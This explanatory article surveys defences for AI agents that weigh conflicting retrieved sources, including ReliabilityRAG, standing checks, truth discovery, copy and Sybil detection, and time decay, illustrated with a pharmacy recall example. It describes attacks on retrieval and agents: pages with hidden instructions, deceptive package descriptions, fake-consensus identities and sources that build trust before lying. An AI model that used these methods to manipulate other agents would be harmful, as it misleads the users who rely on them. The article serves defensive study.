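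Shen and colleagues tested the method with ten documents per question and replaced one with a page containing hidden instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 questions from Natural Questions, a standard benchmark. RobustRAG is an earlier defence that combines answers by their keywords.

| Model | Method | No attack | Top document attacked | Bottom document attacked |
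|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | No defence | 56.2 | 40.0 | 13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | RobustRAG | 46.4 | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| Mistral 7B | ReliabilityRAG | 60.0 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No defence | 58.4 | 37.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RobustRAG | 51.4 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ReliabilityRAG | 60.2 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
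| GPT-4o mini | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

ReliabilityRAG barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack, and it prevented most of the damage when there was. It worked about as well when the planted page contained a false fact instead of an instruction. On a set of 100 news questions, a false page at the top lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 77% to 45% without a defence, and from 76% to 70% with ReliabilityRAG. All three models are now well out of date, and a newer one might need the defence less.

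For larger collections, the researchers give the document at rank i a fixed weight proportional to 0.9^(i−1). With 50 documents, the top one has about 10% of the total weight and the bottom one about 0.06%. The researchers use these weights to draw 20 random samples of two documents each, have the model answer from each sample, and apply the consistency method to the 20 answers.

In the paper's worked example, the attacker's documents have 10% of the weight. Each sample has a 0.9² = 0.81 chance of being clean, and the chance that at least half of the 20 samples are clean is at least 97.86%. This is also the chance of a safe answer, provided the step that combines the answers never fails. But 10% is roughly the weight of the top document alone. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who controlled the top four documents would leave only 43% of samples clean on average, and one who controlled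 the bottom 38 would leave 52%.

In the measurements, the attack's success also depended on rank. On the news questions with Mistral 7B, the attacker got the intended answer about 22% of the time from the top position and 1% from the bottom. The attack succeeded more often from the top position against this method than against RobustRAG, which ignores rank. Shen and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile because reaching the top of a search page is hard. It would be a bad trade-off if the attacker had broken into a site that already ranked first.

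### How genuine the top source has to be

The pharmacy's figures show how much a strict ranking depends on the top source being genuine. Let g be the chance that the regulator's page is genuine, and suppose that an impostor always lists the lot as safe. When the lot is under recall, the page is right only if it is genuine and the regulator hasn't made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.95g. The manufacturer is right with a probability of 0.90. Ranking the regulator first therefore catches more recalls than ranking the manufacturer first only if

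0.95g > 0.90, or g > 0.947.

A forgery rate of about one in nineteen is enough to remove the regulator's advantage over the wholesaler. At g = 0.8, the value used earlier for a page the agent can't verify, the page is correct for only 76% of recalled lots, which is worse than the wholesaler.

An operator who looked only at overall accuracy could miss this. When the lot is safe, the impostor's listing is correct, so forgeries raise the page's accuracy on safe lots. If half of all lots are under recall, the page's overall accuracy is 0.5 + 0.45g. At g = 0.92 this is 91.4%, better than the manufacturer's 90%, but the page catches only 87.4% of recalls.

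A strict order also wastes good evidence. Even if every page is genuine, an agent that follows only the regulator is wrong about 5% of lots. The odds rule with all four sources is wrong about 3.05% of them, because the other three sources can outweigh the regulator when they all contradict it.

The gap widens when the page may be forged. With g at 0.8 and the factor for a safe listing reduced from 19 to 4, the odds rule catches about 96% of recalls, compared with 76% for the regulator's page alone. But it also wrongly pulls 6.2% of safe lots instead of 4%. These figures still assume that the sources are independent, so an operator who isn't sure they are has some reason to rely on the page alone and accept the waste.

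### Authority limited to a subject

A single ranking for all questions also gives sources authority on subjects outside their field. For example, the fertility clinic's hacked website would have authority on an airline's phone number. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) uses the term "standing" for a source's entitlement to make a claim about a particular subject.

Their main example is a coding agent choosing between two software packages. The description of one package falsely states that work on the other has stopped. Its publisher wrote the description under its own name and gave the agent no orders, so neither an identity check nor a search for hidden instructions finds anything wrong. Without settling whether the statement is true, software can ask whether this publisher is entitled to make it:

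A claim is admissible if s = u or s ∈ AUTHORITY(p).

Here s is the verified identity of the source, u is the subject of the claim, p is the kind of statement, and AUTHORITY(p) lists the sources that the platform allows to make such statements about others. A publisher can describe its own package, and the platform can mark any package as discontinued. A language model first has to work out what each sentence is about, which it can get wrong, but the rule itself is a simple lookup.

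Louck and colleagues built 72 such attacks and tried each on two models. Without a defence, 131 of the 144 attempts succeeded. Deleting the sentence that made an inadmissible claim stopped 130 of these 131 attacks and changed none of 348 choices between honest packages. Those choices stayed the same partly because the check rarely flags real descriptions. It flagged only 6 of 645 pairs.

CaMeL, which tracks where data comes from, did badly on the same task. With a strict policy it refused to choose a package, because every package name came from the catalogue, and with permissive policies it stopped no attacks. The researchers wrote these policies themselves because CaMeL has none for package catalogues. A valid signature on the package also made little difference, and 69 of 72 attacks succeeded. When each description named its publisher as the speaker, all 72 succeeded, and the model repeated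 the attribution before acting on the claim.

A rule based on standing accepts a publisher's claims about its own package, even when the publisher is lying. The rule also depends on the identity check, because an impostor who passes as the regulator gets the regulator's standing.

Applied strictly, the rule can also exclude honest sources. Suppose the pharmacy's operator lets the agent use only the regulator's and the manufacturer's reports on a lot's recall status. The agent then discards correct reports from the wholesaler and the trade site, puts the odds of a recall at 9 to 19, and calls a recalled lot safe. Adding the wholesaler to the list raises the odds to 36 to 19, and the agent correctly treats the lot as recalled.

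### Who sets the order

Louck and colleagues treat the contents of AUTHORITY(p) as a question of governance. The other rankings raise the same question, and the answer often depends on how somebody happened to build the system. Pandey notes that memory systems and skill files come from separate developers, and no standard determines which should take precedence. The engineer who combines them decides, or leaves the choice to whatever preferences the model acquired in training.

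Neither order is obviously right. If skill files always take priority, the agent can't make exceptions that its user has good reasons for. If memory always takes priority, the agent may skip a security update because the user once did things differently. The permission conflicts show the risk of letting one party set the order for everyone. Without a stated order, GPT-OSS usually respected a user's ban on an action such as deleting accounts or migrating a database, and followed the skill file only 28% of the time. Adding one sentence that gave skill files priority raised this to 90%, although the sentence didn't mention safety or permissions. An engineer might add such a sentence to settle conflicts about server addresses and never learn that it had also overridden users' bans.

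In ReliabilityRAG's tests, a re-ranking model produced the order by re-sorting Google's search results according to how well they seemed to answer the question. A relevant page can still be deceptive, and an attacker can write a page to fit a question exactly, as the scammers did with the airline's "escalation line". An operator who uses a search order therefore also accepts someone else's judgement of what the order should measure.

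Asking users to rank sources themselves also has problems. Wang and colleagues argue that trust labels don't match how people think about their data, and that most people can't write policies in a formal language. Having a model write the rules isn't yet a full substitute. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system whose automatically generated rules covered only about 71% of the constraints an agent needed.

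## Learning reliability from agreement between sources

An operator who fixes the order of sources in advance has to know how reliable each one is. Truth discovery methods estimate reliability from the sources' own claims, without anyone checking the answers. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) explains that a source that often provides true information is rated highly reliable, and its claims are then more likely to be accepted as true. The agent starts out knowing neither the truth nor the reliabilities, so it guesses one, uses the guess to estimate the other, and repeats.

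A plain vote among sources, the usual first method, can give the wrong answer. When Li and colleagues looked up the height of Mount Everest, the most common answer among the top search results was 29,035 feet. The figure they treat as correct, 29,029 feet, came from Wikipedia.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose the pharmacy agent doesn't know the reliabilities used so far. It has only three sources' answers for the affected lot number in each of four earlier recalls.

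| Recall | Manufacturer | Wholesaler | Trade site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| B | 23 | 24 | 23 |
| C | 31 | 31 | 32 |
| D | 42 | 41 | 43 |

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, use the following procedure, where N is the number of sources:

1. Give every source a weight v of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights of the sources behind each answer, and accept the answer with the largest total.
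3. For each source, calculate w = (its answers that match the accepted ones)/(questions it answered).
4. Set the source's new weight to v = Nw − 1, and return to step 2 until the weights stop changing.

If a question has N possible answers, a source that guesses at random is right 1/N of the time and gets a weight of 0. A source that does worse gets a negative weight.

In the first round, lots 11, 23 and 31 each win by two votes to one. Recall D is a three-way tie, so the agent leaves it out for now. The manufacturer matches the accepted answer on all three of these recalls, the wholesaler on two and the trade site on one. With N = 3, their new weights are 2, 1 and 0.

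In the second round, the first three answers stay the same, and the weights break the tie on recall D. Lot 42 has a weight of 2, lot 41 has 1 and lot 43 has 0, so the agent accepts lot 42. The manufacturer has now matched the accepted answer four times out of four, the wholesaler twice and the trade site once, which gives them weights of 2, 0.5 and −0.25. Another round changes nothing, so the agent stops.

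A plain vote could only have chosen recall D's lot at random. Truth discovery can also overrule a majority. In an example from Li and colleagues, two of three sources give Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace, but the method accepts Hawaii because the third source has a better record on other politicians.

### From databases to language models

These methods come from data integration, the work of merging databases that contradict each other. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) describes an early one, TruthFinder (2008), which starts from the chance that every source behind a value is wrong. If T is a source's trust, that chance is the product of (1 − T) over those sources. TruthFinder scores the value by the negative logarithm of the product, −Σ ln(1 − T). It then turns the scores into confidences between 0 and 1, and sets each source's trust to the average confidence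 of its values. Waguih and Berti-Équille compared 12 such algorithms and found that none was consistently the best.

Hwang and colleagues applied the idea to language models that answer from retrieved documents. Their system, RA-RAG, learns its weights from the sources' answers, whereas the similarly named ReliabilityRAG takes its ranking from a search engine. A language model answers a set of fact-checking questions from each source's documents separately. Other software discards answers that the documents don't support and groups answers with the same meaning, before RA-RAG runs the four steps above.

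RA-RAG answers a new question using only the four most reliable sources that have relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the text the model processed by 99.1% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

The researchers also tested the system with nine sources, some of them adversaries. Honest sources were right 90% of the time and adversaries 10%, and each source covered about 60% of the questions. RA-RAG learned its weights from 200 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 1,400 other questions with Llama 3 8B, a small model.

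| Adversaries among the nine | Majority vote | Learned weights | True reliabilities as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 3 | 68.6 | 71.7 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

The learned weights worked about as well as the true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were adversaries. But the researchers had each adversary choose its wrong answers independently from a list of nine, so adversaries rarely agreed. Seven sources run by one attacker could all give the same wrong answer. That answer would then get most of the votes in the first round, and the attacker's sources would probably end up with the highest weights.

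Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, while fact-checks gave 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738. The estimates ranked the three sources in the same order as the fact-checks and differed from them by no more than 0.08.

### When sources copy each other

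Most truth-discovery methods assume that sources err independently. Suppose the trade site in the worked example had copied the wholesaler and so reported lots 11, 24, 31 and 41. Lots 24 and 41 would win by two votes to one. The wholesaler and the trade site would match the accepted answers every time and each get a weight of 2, while the manufacturer would match only twice and get 0.5. If the manufacturer was right about all four recalls, the agent would have ranked its best source last, and further rounds wouldn't correct this.

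*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) reports the same reversal among language models. The study's 13 agents shared five base models, so many of them tended to make the same mistakes. On 160 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, the six agents based on Llama 3.2 each answered 43% to 49% correctly, while the four based on Qwen 2.5 each answered 76% to 83% correctly.

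A majority vote of all 13 was right 62.4% of the time. TruthFinder was right 52.5% of the time, and Dawid–Skene, a standard method for estimating each source's error rate, 50.0%. Dawid–Skene's answers matched the Llama group's most common answer on 98.8% of questions, and it ranked that group as the most reliable. The method does work when agents err independently. On simulated agents of that kind, it was right 99.2% of the time, compared with 97.8% for majority voting.

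Berti-Equille's remedy is to give each of k agents with the same base model a weight of 1/k, so that together they count as about one vote. On a small set of questions, this raised accuracy to 71.6% without any checked answers. On a larger set of 10,000 questions, the gain was smaller, from 67.4% to 70.7%. A version that grouped agents by how often they agreed also reached 71.6% on the small set and ranked the agents in nearly the right order.

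The same discount lowers accuracy when the largest group is right. Berti-Equille also tried many smaller pools drawn from the 13 agents. On MMLU, discounting by base model beat a majority vote in 98% of the random pools whose largest group was not the most accurate, but lost in 84% of those whose largest group was the most accurate. Neither of the two statistics Berti-Equille tried could distinguish these cases without checked answers.

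In the recall example, the odds of a recall are 84 to 4, a probability of 0.955, once the doubt about the regulator's page is included. If the trade site merely repeated the manufacturer's bulletin, the agent has to discount it by removing its factor of 7/3. The odds then fall to 36 to 4 and the probability to 0.90, so the agent still pulls the lot.

### How shared errors reveal copying

Agreement on false answers is much better evidence of copying than agreement on true ones, because two honest sources agree whenever both are right. Fang, Sheng and colleagues (2017) explain in *SmartMTD* that if a question has F possible false answers and two sources each pick one independently, they pick the same one with probability 1/F. With nine possible wrong lot numbers for each recall, two sources that are both wrong about the same four recalls would match on all four by chance about once in 6,600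 cases.

A shared wrong answer is weaker evidence of a common origin when the question is yes-or-no, because two sources that are both wrong must give the same answer. For a question such as whether a lot is under recall, the agent has to look at how often both sources are wrong about the same lot. If a wholesaler and a trade site have reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.70 and err independently, both will be wrong about 6% of lots. A figure of 15% would mean that they probably have a common origin.

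However, the agent can find shared errors only if it knows which answers are wrong. In the copied version of the worked example, the wholesaler and the trade site make the same errors on lots 24 and 41. The agent has accepted both wrong answers as true, so it finds no shared errors.

Berti-Equille tested this problem by adding agents that all gave the same wrong answers to science questions. Discounting agents for shared errors failed, with accuracy of about 46%. Discounting by base model kept accuracy at about 86% when the added agents openly shared a base model. When those agents hid their common origin, discounting by raw agreement still gave about 72% accuracy.

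An agent can also detect copying from the wording of reports, without knowing what is true. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared the text of 200,000 news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the linked pairs it examined came from news agencies, outlets with the same owner, or syndication.

Language models can mistake such copies for support from independent sources. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of false claims about invented people after one report and 90% after three identical reprints. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that newer versions have since replaced, the rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be due to chance. Adding a note that the reprints were all one wire story made Gemini reject every claim, including the true ones, so it became more cautious but no better at telling true claims from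 false ones.

Metales and colleagues had more success by removing the copies before the model saw them. They inserted claims into about 15,000 real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. When phi4 saw every report, it accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With the copies removed, it accepted 9% of the false claims that had spread through plain copies, and the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points.

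Comparing wording doesn't catch a copy that a language model has rewritten. The researchers therefore also measured how much of a later report r is new compared with an earlier one, o:

N = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|,

where E is the set of names, numbers, dates and quotations in a report. The numerator counts the items in r that don't appear in o, and a report with N below 0.4 counts as a copy. This caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17% of ordinary articles that drew on the same source as an earlier one, because journalists usually add details of their own. A trade reporter who reworked the manufacturer's bulletin would probably count as an independent source.

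### Many false identities

An attacker can also invent sources. In a Sybil attack, one person creates many false identities, which makes it easy to fake a consensus. Suppose an attacker adds three pages that list the lot as safe, and the agent gives each a reliability of 0.70. The odds of a recall become 84 to 4 × (7/3)³, or about 84 to 51, and its probability falls from 0.955 to 0.62. A fourth page lowers it to 0.41, and the agent dispenses the lot.

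If the agent could tell that the three pages had the same author, it would count them once and the probability would be 0.90. Copy detection may not help, because the attacker can write pages that differ from each other, as the pages in SearchGEO did.

The agent could also give new pages a reliability of 0.50 instead of 0.70. Each page would then have a factor of 1, so the odds wouldn't change however many such pages there were. By contrast, truth discovery as described above gives every source the same weight at the start, and false identities that agree with one another can then raise each other's scores.

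*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) likewise notes that an attacker can trivially create enough identities to outnumber the honest voters in a majority vote. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues, 2026) tested four truth-discovery methods, including TruthFinder. All four collapsed at around the point where the number of false identities answering a question matched the number of sources giving the most popular honest answer. That took between 5 and 10 identities in a dataset of book authors, and about 20 in a crowdsourcing dataset.

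Defences mostly try to make identities harder to obtain. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (Mohaisen and Kim, 2013) divides them into certification by a trusted party, resource tests (such as a puzzle each identity must solve) and social network analysis. Any such barrier also burdens honest newcomers, such as a new trade site with accurate news about recalls.

Maguluri and colleagues instead rank sources by their history before the dispute, such as how many books a shop has listed or how well a worker did on a separate test. Identities that the attacker has just created have no such history, so adding more of them doesn't help the attacker. On the crowdsourcing data, two of the older methods were more accurate when there were few false identities. The defence also assumes that the attacker can't build up a history.

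### Earning trust before the attack

A patient attacker can build a record of reliability. Suppose a new site copies the manufacturer's recall notices for a year, which takes almost no effort, and 99 of its first 100 claims match the answers the agent accepts. Its estimated reliability is 0.99, which gives it a factor of 99, compared with the regulator's 19. If it then lists the recalled lot as safe, the odds of a recall become 84 to 396 and the probability falls to 0.175. This one site lowers the probability more than three unknown sites do.

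The site's good record keeps its average high after the lie. Even if the agent recognised every further false claim, it would take 42 of them to bring the site's average below the trade site's 0.70. Giving less weight to old performance would reduce that number.

Limiting how much any one source can count also helps. If the agent allows a one-in-twenty chance that the site has turned hostile, the earlier formula for a page that may be forged reduces the site's factor from 99 to about 17. The probability of a recall is then 0.56, barely enough to pull the lot. The agent could also refuse to credit a site for notices that the manufacturer had already published, since copying them is weak evidence of how reliable the site is when it contradicts the manufacturer. Honest trade sites would lose credit too, because much of their work is repeating such notices.

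An attacker can avoid the wait by taking over a source that is already trusted, as the Associated Press hackers did. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this risk for RA-RAG, which updates its estimates only periodically and so could keep giving a hacked account a high weight. Learned weights, unlike a fixed ranking, can fall once the false claims appear in the record, but the agent may have acted on those claims by then.

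### What learning needs that a fixed ranking doesn't

To learn weights, an agent needs a history of questions that several sources have answered. Hwang and colleagues say their method is hard to apply to specialised topics because there are few references to compare. Drug recalls may well be such a topic, since a trade site might cover only the largest ones. If the wholesaler and the trade site rarely report on the same lots, the agent learns little from comparing them.

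Having some checked answers also helps a lot. In Berti-Equille's study, an agent chosen for its score on 20 checked questions beat every method of combining answers on three of four benchmarks. On MMLU, the chosen agent was right 80.5% of the time, against 71.1% for the vote discounted by base model. Choosing an agent this way amounts to using a fixed ranking based on a short test. Treating the checked answers as known truths in the learning procedure helped much less. Even when Berti-Equille supplied the answers to 20% of the questions, accuracy on the rest changed by at most two percentage points.

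The pharmacy couldn't count on such a large gain from 20 checks. Berti-Equille's agents differed widely in accuracy, so a short test was often enough to find a good one. The pharmacy's sources are closer in reliability. If it checked 20 lots, the wholesaler (reliability 0.80) would score at least as well as the manufacturer (0.90) about one time in four.

An operator can combine the two approaches by starting from a fixed ranking and adjusting it according to each source's record. Li and colleagues note that some truth-discovery methods can take in prior knowledge about sources. The pharmacy could start the regulator at 0.95 and unfamiliar sources at 0.50, and change these figures only when a lot's true status becomes known. A site that copied the manufacturer could still earn trust this way, but pages could not earn it merely by agreeing with one another.

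## Lowering trust as claims and credentials age

The wholesaler's reliability of 0.80 is based on its answers to past questions, but the agent applies it to everything in the wholesaler's feed today, including entries that nobody has updated for a month. This can mislead the agent in three ways. A claim may have been true when the source published it and since become false. The source may have become less reliable, so the agent's estimate is too high. The name may also have a new owner, who benefits from the previous owner's reputation. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix another. For example, trusting old claims less does not protect the agent from a stranger who buys an old web address and publishes claims dated today.

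### An old bankruptcy story, September 2008

On 10 December 2002 the Chicago Tribune published an article on the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company. Almost six years later, the same article cut the company's market value by about $1.2 billion within minutes.

A copy of the article was still on the website of a Florida newspaper, the Sun-Sentinel. In *Update on United Airlines story*, Josh Cohen (2008), a manager at Google News, wrote that a link to it appeared in the site's list of popular business stories on the night of 6 September 2008. Google's software had visited the list 19 minutes earlier and found no such link, so it followed the link to what looked like a new page. The article had no dateline and the only date on the page was 7 September 2008, so Google News indexed it as new. Google had an interest in blaming the newspaper's page, but a Washington Post reporter gave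 a broadly similar account in PBS's *United Airlines Tallies Damage from False Stock Report*, saying that the article carried no date and that Google gave it the date of its own search.

On Monday 8 September, a reporter for a newsletter about troubled companies' bonds searched the web for "bankruptcy 2008" and found the article. According to the newsletter's publisher in the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*, the reporter thought it was new because of the date and because the page also had an item on Hurricane Ike, then in the news. The reporter sent a summary to Bloomberg, whose terminals many traders use.

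Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstruct what followed. The summary reached Bloomberg at about 10:53 a.m., when United's shares stood at $11.85. They began to drop sharply at 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00, about 76% below the previous close. Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07. Bloomberg carried United's denial at 11:16 and a correction at 11:29. Trading resumed at 12:30 near $11.25, and the shares ended the day at $10.92, 11.2% below the previous close.

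Nobody had forged the article or broken into a website. Checks would have confirmed that the newspaper was real and found nothing wrong with its record. The text did contain a clue, which was a United share price of 97 cents.

### Half-lives and expiry dates

An agent that knows a claim's age can reduce its weight gradually. In exponential decay, the weight falls by the same proportion in every equal period. If t is the age and h is the half-life, the remaining share is

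d = 0.5^(t/h).

Some papers write this as e^(−βt), which is the same curve with β = 0.693/h.

The agent shouldn't simply multiply a source's reliability by d. On a yes-or-no question, a reliability of 0.40 would mean that the source is usually wrong, so an old report of a recall would count as evidence that the lot is safe. A claim too old to be of any use should have a reliability of 0.50, so only the part above 0.50 should decay:

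r(t) = 0.5 + (r₀ − 0.5) × 0.5^(t/h),

where r₀ is the reliability of a fresh claim.

Suppose the wholesaler's entry is 30 days old and the pharmacy's operator has chosen a half-life of 30 days. The entry's reliability is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, and its factor falls from 4 to 0.65/0.35, or 13/7. The manufacturer's bulletin and the trade site's report are fresh and independent. The regulator's page, which the agent can't verify, keeps its reduced factor of 4 for "safe". The factors for "recalled" multiply to 9 × 13/7 × 7/3 = 39. The odds of a recall are 39 to 4, a probability of 0.907, down from 0.955 with a fresh entry.

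A hard expiry date is simpler. The claim keeps its full weight until a set age and then loses all of it. The table compares the two rules as the wholesaler's entry gets older.

| Age of entry | Reliability, 30-day half-life | Factor | Probability of a recall | Probability with a 45-day expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| 15 days | 0.71 | 2.47 | 0.929 | 0.955 |
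| 30 days | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.907 | 0.955 |
| 60 days | 0.575 | 1.35 | 0.877 | 0.840 |
| 90 days | 0.54 | 1.16 | 0.859 | 0.840 |

An expiry date is easy to audit and suits credentials such as certificates, which somebody has to renew anyway. It is crude for claims, because the probability drops from 0.955 to 0.840 overnight even though nothing has happened to the lot.

The decay formula is exactly right in one simple case. Suppose a lot switches between "safe" and "recalled" at the same constant rate in both directions. The chance that its status today matches its status t days ago is then 0.5 + 0.5d for some half-life. An old claim is right today if it was right then and the status matches, or if it was wrong then and the status differs. Adding the two gives

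r₀(0.5 + 0.5d) + (1 − r₀)(0.5 − 0.5d) = 0.5 + (r₀ − 0.5)d.

In practice, however, a safe lot may be recalled at any time, but a recalled lot seldom becomes safe again. A "safe" status should therefore lose weight quickly as it ages and a "recalled" status hardly at all, so the figure of 0.907 is probably too low.

### A reputation that forgets

The agent's estimate of a source can age in a similar way. Instead of averaging all past results equally, the agent can update a score R after each claim it has been able to check:

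new R = λ × old R + (1 − λ) × x,

where x is 1 if the claim was right and 0 if it was wrong, and λ is a number slightly below 1. With λ at 0.95, a result's influence halves after about 14 further results.

This makes it harder to exploit a long record. For the site that copied recall notices for a year, the forgetting score falls below 0.70 after 7 recognised false claims, whereas a plain average takes 42.

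The score also reacts more strongly to honest mistakes. One error by the manufacturer lowers its score from 0.90 to 0.855 and its factor from 9 to 5.9. In a plain average over about 100 claims, the same error would leave the factor at 8.2. Forgetting makes it easier for a dishonest source to recover. After its 7 false claims, the copying site could get back above 0.95 by copying 36 more notices. With a plain average, it would need more than 700 after 42 false claims.

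Neither version changes while a source is silent, so an account that somebody revives after five years would return with its old score. An agent can fix this by giving each past result a weight w = 0.5^(age/h) and adding a small allowance for ignorance:

R = (1 + Σwx)/(2 + Σw).

The 1 and the 2 add two imaginary past results, one right and one wrong. A source that has just been right 99 times out of 100 scores 0.98. After five half-lives without a new claim it scores 0.80, and the score keeps falling towards 0.50.

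### Putting newer documents first

Many systems apply decay earlier, when they choose which documents a language model will read. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, tested a typical rule:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × 0.5^(age/14).

Similarity measures how closely a document matches the question, and age is in days. The table shows the share of questions for which the newest relevant document reached the top ten results.

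| Documents | Questions | Similarity alone | Default score | Best settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented security logs | 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CERT logon records | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Published software vulnerabilities | 5 | 0% | 40% | 60% |

The perfect score on the invented logs means little because documents on the same topic were so alike that the rule mostly sorted them by date. Grofsky calls the result a sanity check. The 849,579 logon records also had nearly identical text, and Grofsky treats them as real data although the CERT dataset is synthetic. The default settings failed completely on these records, and the rule worked only with a half-life of 3 days and a weight of 0.3 on similarity.

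The software vulnerability test is the only one on varied, real text. It used 4,500 records published between June 2025 and March 2026. The improvement from 0% to 40% and then 60% is only two and then three questions out of five, and Grofsky chose the best settings using those same questions. As freshness improved, the share of relevant documents in the top ten fell from 84% with similarity alone to 76% with the default score and 68% with the best settings for freshness.

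The rule couldn't rank a new document near the top if it matched the question poorly. The newest record on privilege escalation, a way for an attacker to gain extra permissions, ranked 2,173rd by similarity, and the rule raised it only to 104th. In four of the five questions, the newest relevant record wasn't among the 50 most similar, so a system that selects 50 documents by similarity before considering their dates would have discarded it. The experiment also contained no false documents, so it shows how well the rule finds new claims but not how often those claims are true.

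### Different lifetimes for different facts

Using a single half-life for every fact assumes that a blood pressure reading and a blood type go out of date at the same rate. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented record of a melanoma patient. The record includes a BRAF gene mutation, which matters for choosing a treatment and doesn't go out of date. Each fact's score is its similarity to a question about the patient's current status, multiplied by a freshness value that depends on the fact's age and lifetime. The lifetime is roughly the time freshness takes to fall to 37%.

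| Fact | Age in days | Its own lifetime | Score with its own lifetime | Score if every lifetime were 98 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current treatment | 10 | 98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| BRAF mutation | 160 | 3,847 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Latest blood pressure reading | 102 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Discontinued treatment | 130 | 98 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The last column is a separate calculation using e^(−age/98) for every fact. With this single lifetime, the permanent genetic result ranks below a treatment the doctors have stopped and a blood pressure reading more than three months old.

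Karhade's system learns a separate lifetime for each kind of fact from how often that kind comes up and how much its value changes. On a constructed collection of 118,247 facts, applying a single decay rate to every fact scored 0.015 on a measure of ranking quality whose maximum is 1. Learned lifetimes scored 0.260, slightly below the 0.274 scored by ignoring time. They did slightly better than ignoring time on the share of the top five results that were still current, at 26.3% against 25.3%.

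The evidence that lifetimes differ is stronger, because part of it comes from real data. Karhade followed 11,157 facts through the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles. Editors never replaced the category labels in the sample. Entries in information boxes typically lasted about ten years, ordinary sections 93 days and opening sentences 43 days. But editors can rewrite an opening sentence when no fact has changed, so these lifetimes partly measure editing habits. A second dataset showed similar variety, but its 1,163 patients were simulated.

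Both datasets also suggest that exponential decay has the wrong shape. It assumes that a fact is equally likely to be replaced on any day, however long it has lasted. Karhade found that in nearly every group, facts became less likely to change the longer they had survived. The exception, in the simulated records, was chemotherapy drugs, which patients receive on a fixed schedule. An exponential rule fitted to young facts would therefore lower trust in old ones too quickly.

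Other half-lives in use are often guesses. *ANML* (Zahn, Beton and Chana, 2026), a system for weighting the data used to train models, assigns half-lives of about 700 years to mathematics, 70 to established science, 7 to machine learning and 1.4 to news. Such decay can help when older data is less reliable, but it increases error otherwise. In a test on unchanging data, adding decay raised the error from 4.6% to 5.5%. When the oldest labels were deliberately made unreliable, it reduced the error from 15.0% to 13.3%.

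In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted half-lives to the ages of pages that four Chinese AI services cited, and got about 39 days for time-sensitive questions and 68 days for others. These half-lives measure how strongly the cited pages lean towards recent publication, not how long a page remains correct, which is what an operator needs to know.

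A sensible rule for the pharmacy is to set each claim's decay rate by its content. If "recalled" doesn't decay and "safe" keeps the 30-day half-life, the wholesaler's month-old entry regains its factor of 4. If the regulator's "safe" listing were also 30 days old, its factor would fall from 4 to about 1.9, and the probability of a recall would rise to 0.978.

### Chronofy's cut-off

Decay reduces the weight of an old claim but never tells the agent that its evidence is too old to use. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, add such a rule. Their system gives each piece of evidence the weight

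w = q × c × e^(−β × age),

where q is the source's reliability, c is the system's confidence in the link between the evidence and the question, and β is the decay rate for that type of fact. Software removes anything whose weight is below a threshold before the language model sees it.

After the model has reasoned, the software runs a second check, calculating q × e^(−β × age) for every fact the model used. If the lowest value is below another threshold, the system asks for new data of that fact's type instead of answering.

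Because weights decay, the first threshold gives each claim an expiry date that depends on its source. With a 30-day half-life, a threshold of 0.5 and c equal to 1, a claim from the wholesaler expires after about 20 days and one from the regulator after about 28. The wholesaler's 30-day-old entry has a weight of 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40, so the agent drops it, which lowers the probability of a recall to 0.84 (odds of 21 to 4).

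Syed and colleagues base the second check on the principle that a conclusion can't be more certain than its weakest premise. This is reasonable when each step of the reasoning depends on the one before. The pharmacy's sources are closer to independent evidence, so a stale report that agrees with two fresh ones is no reason to refuse an answer.

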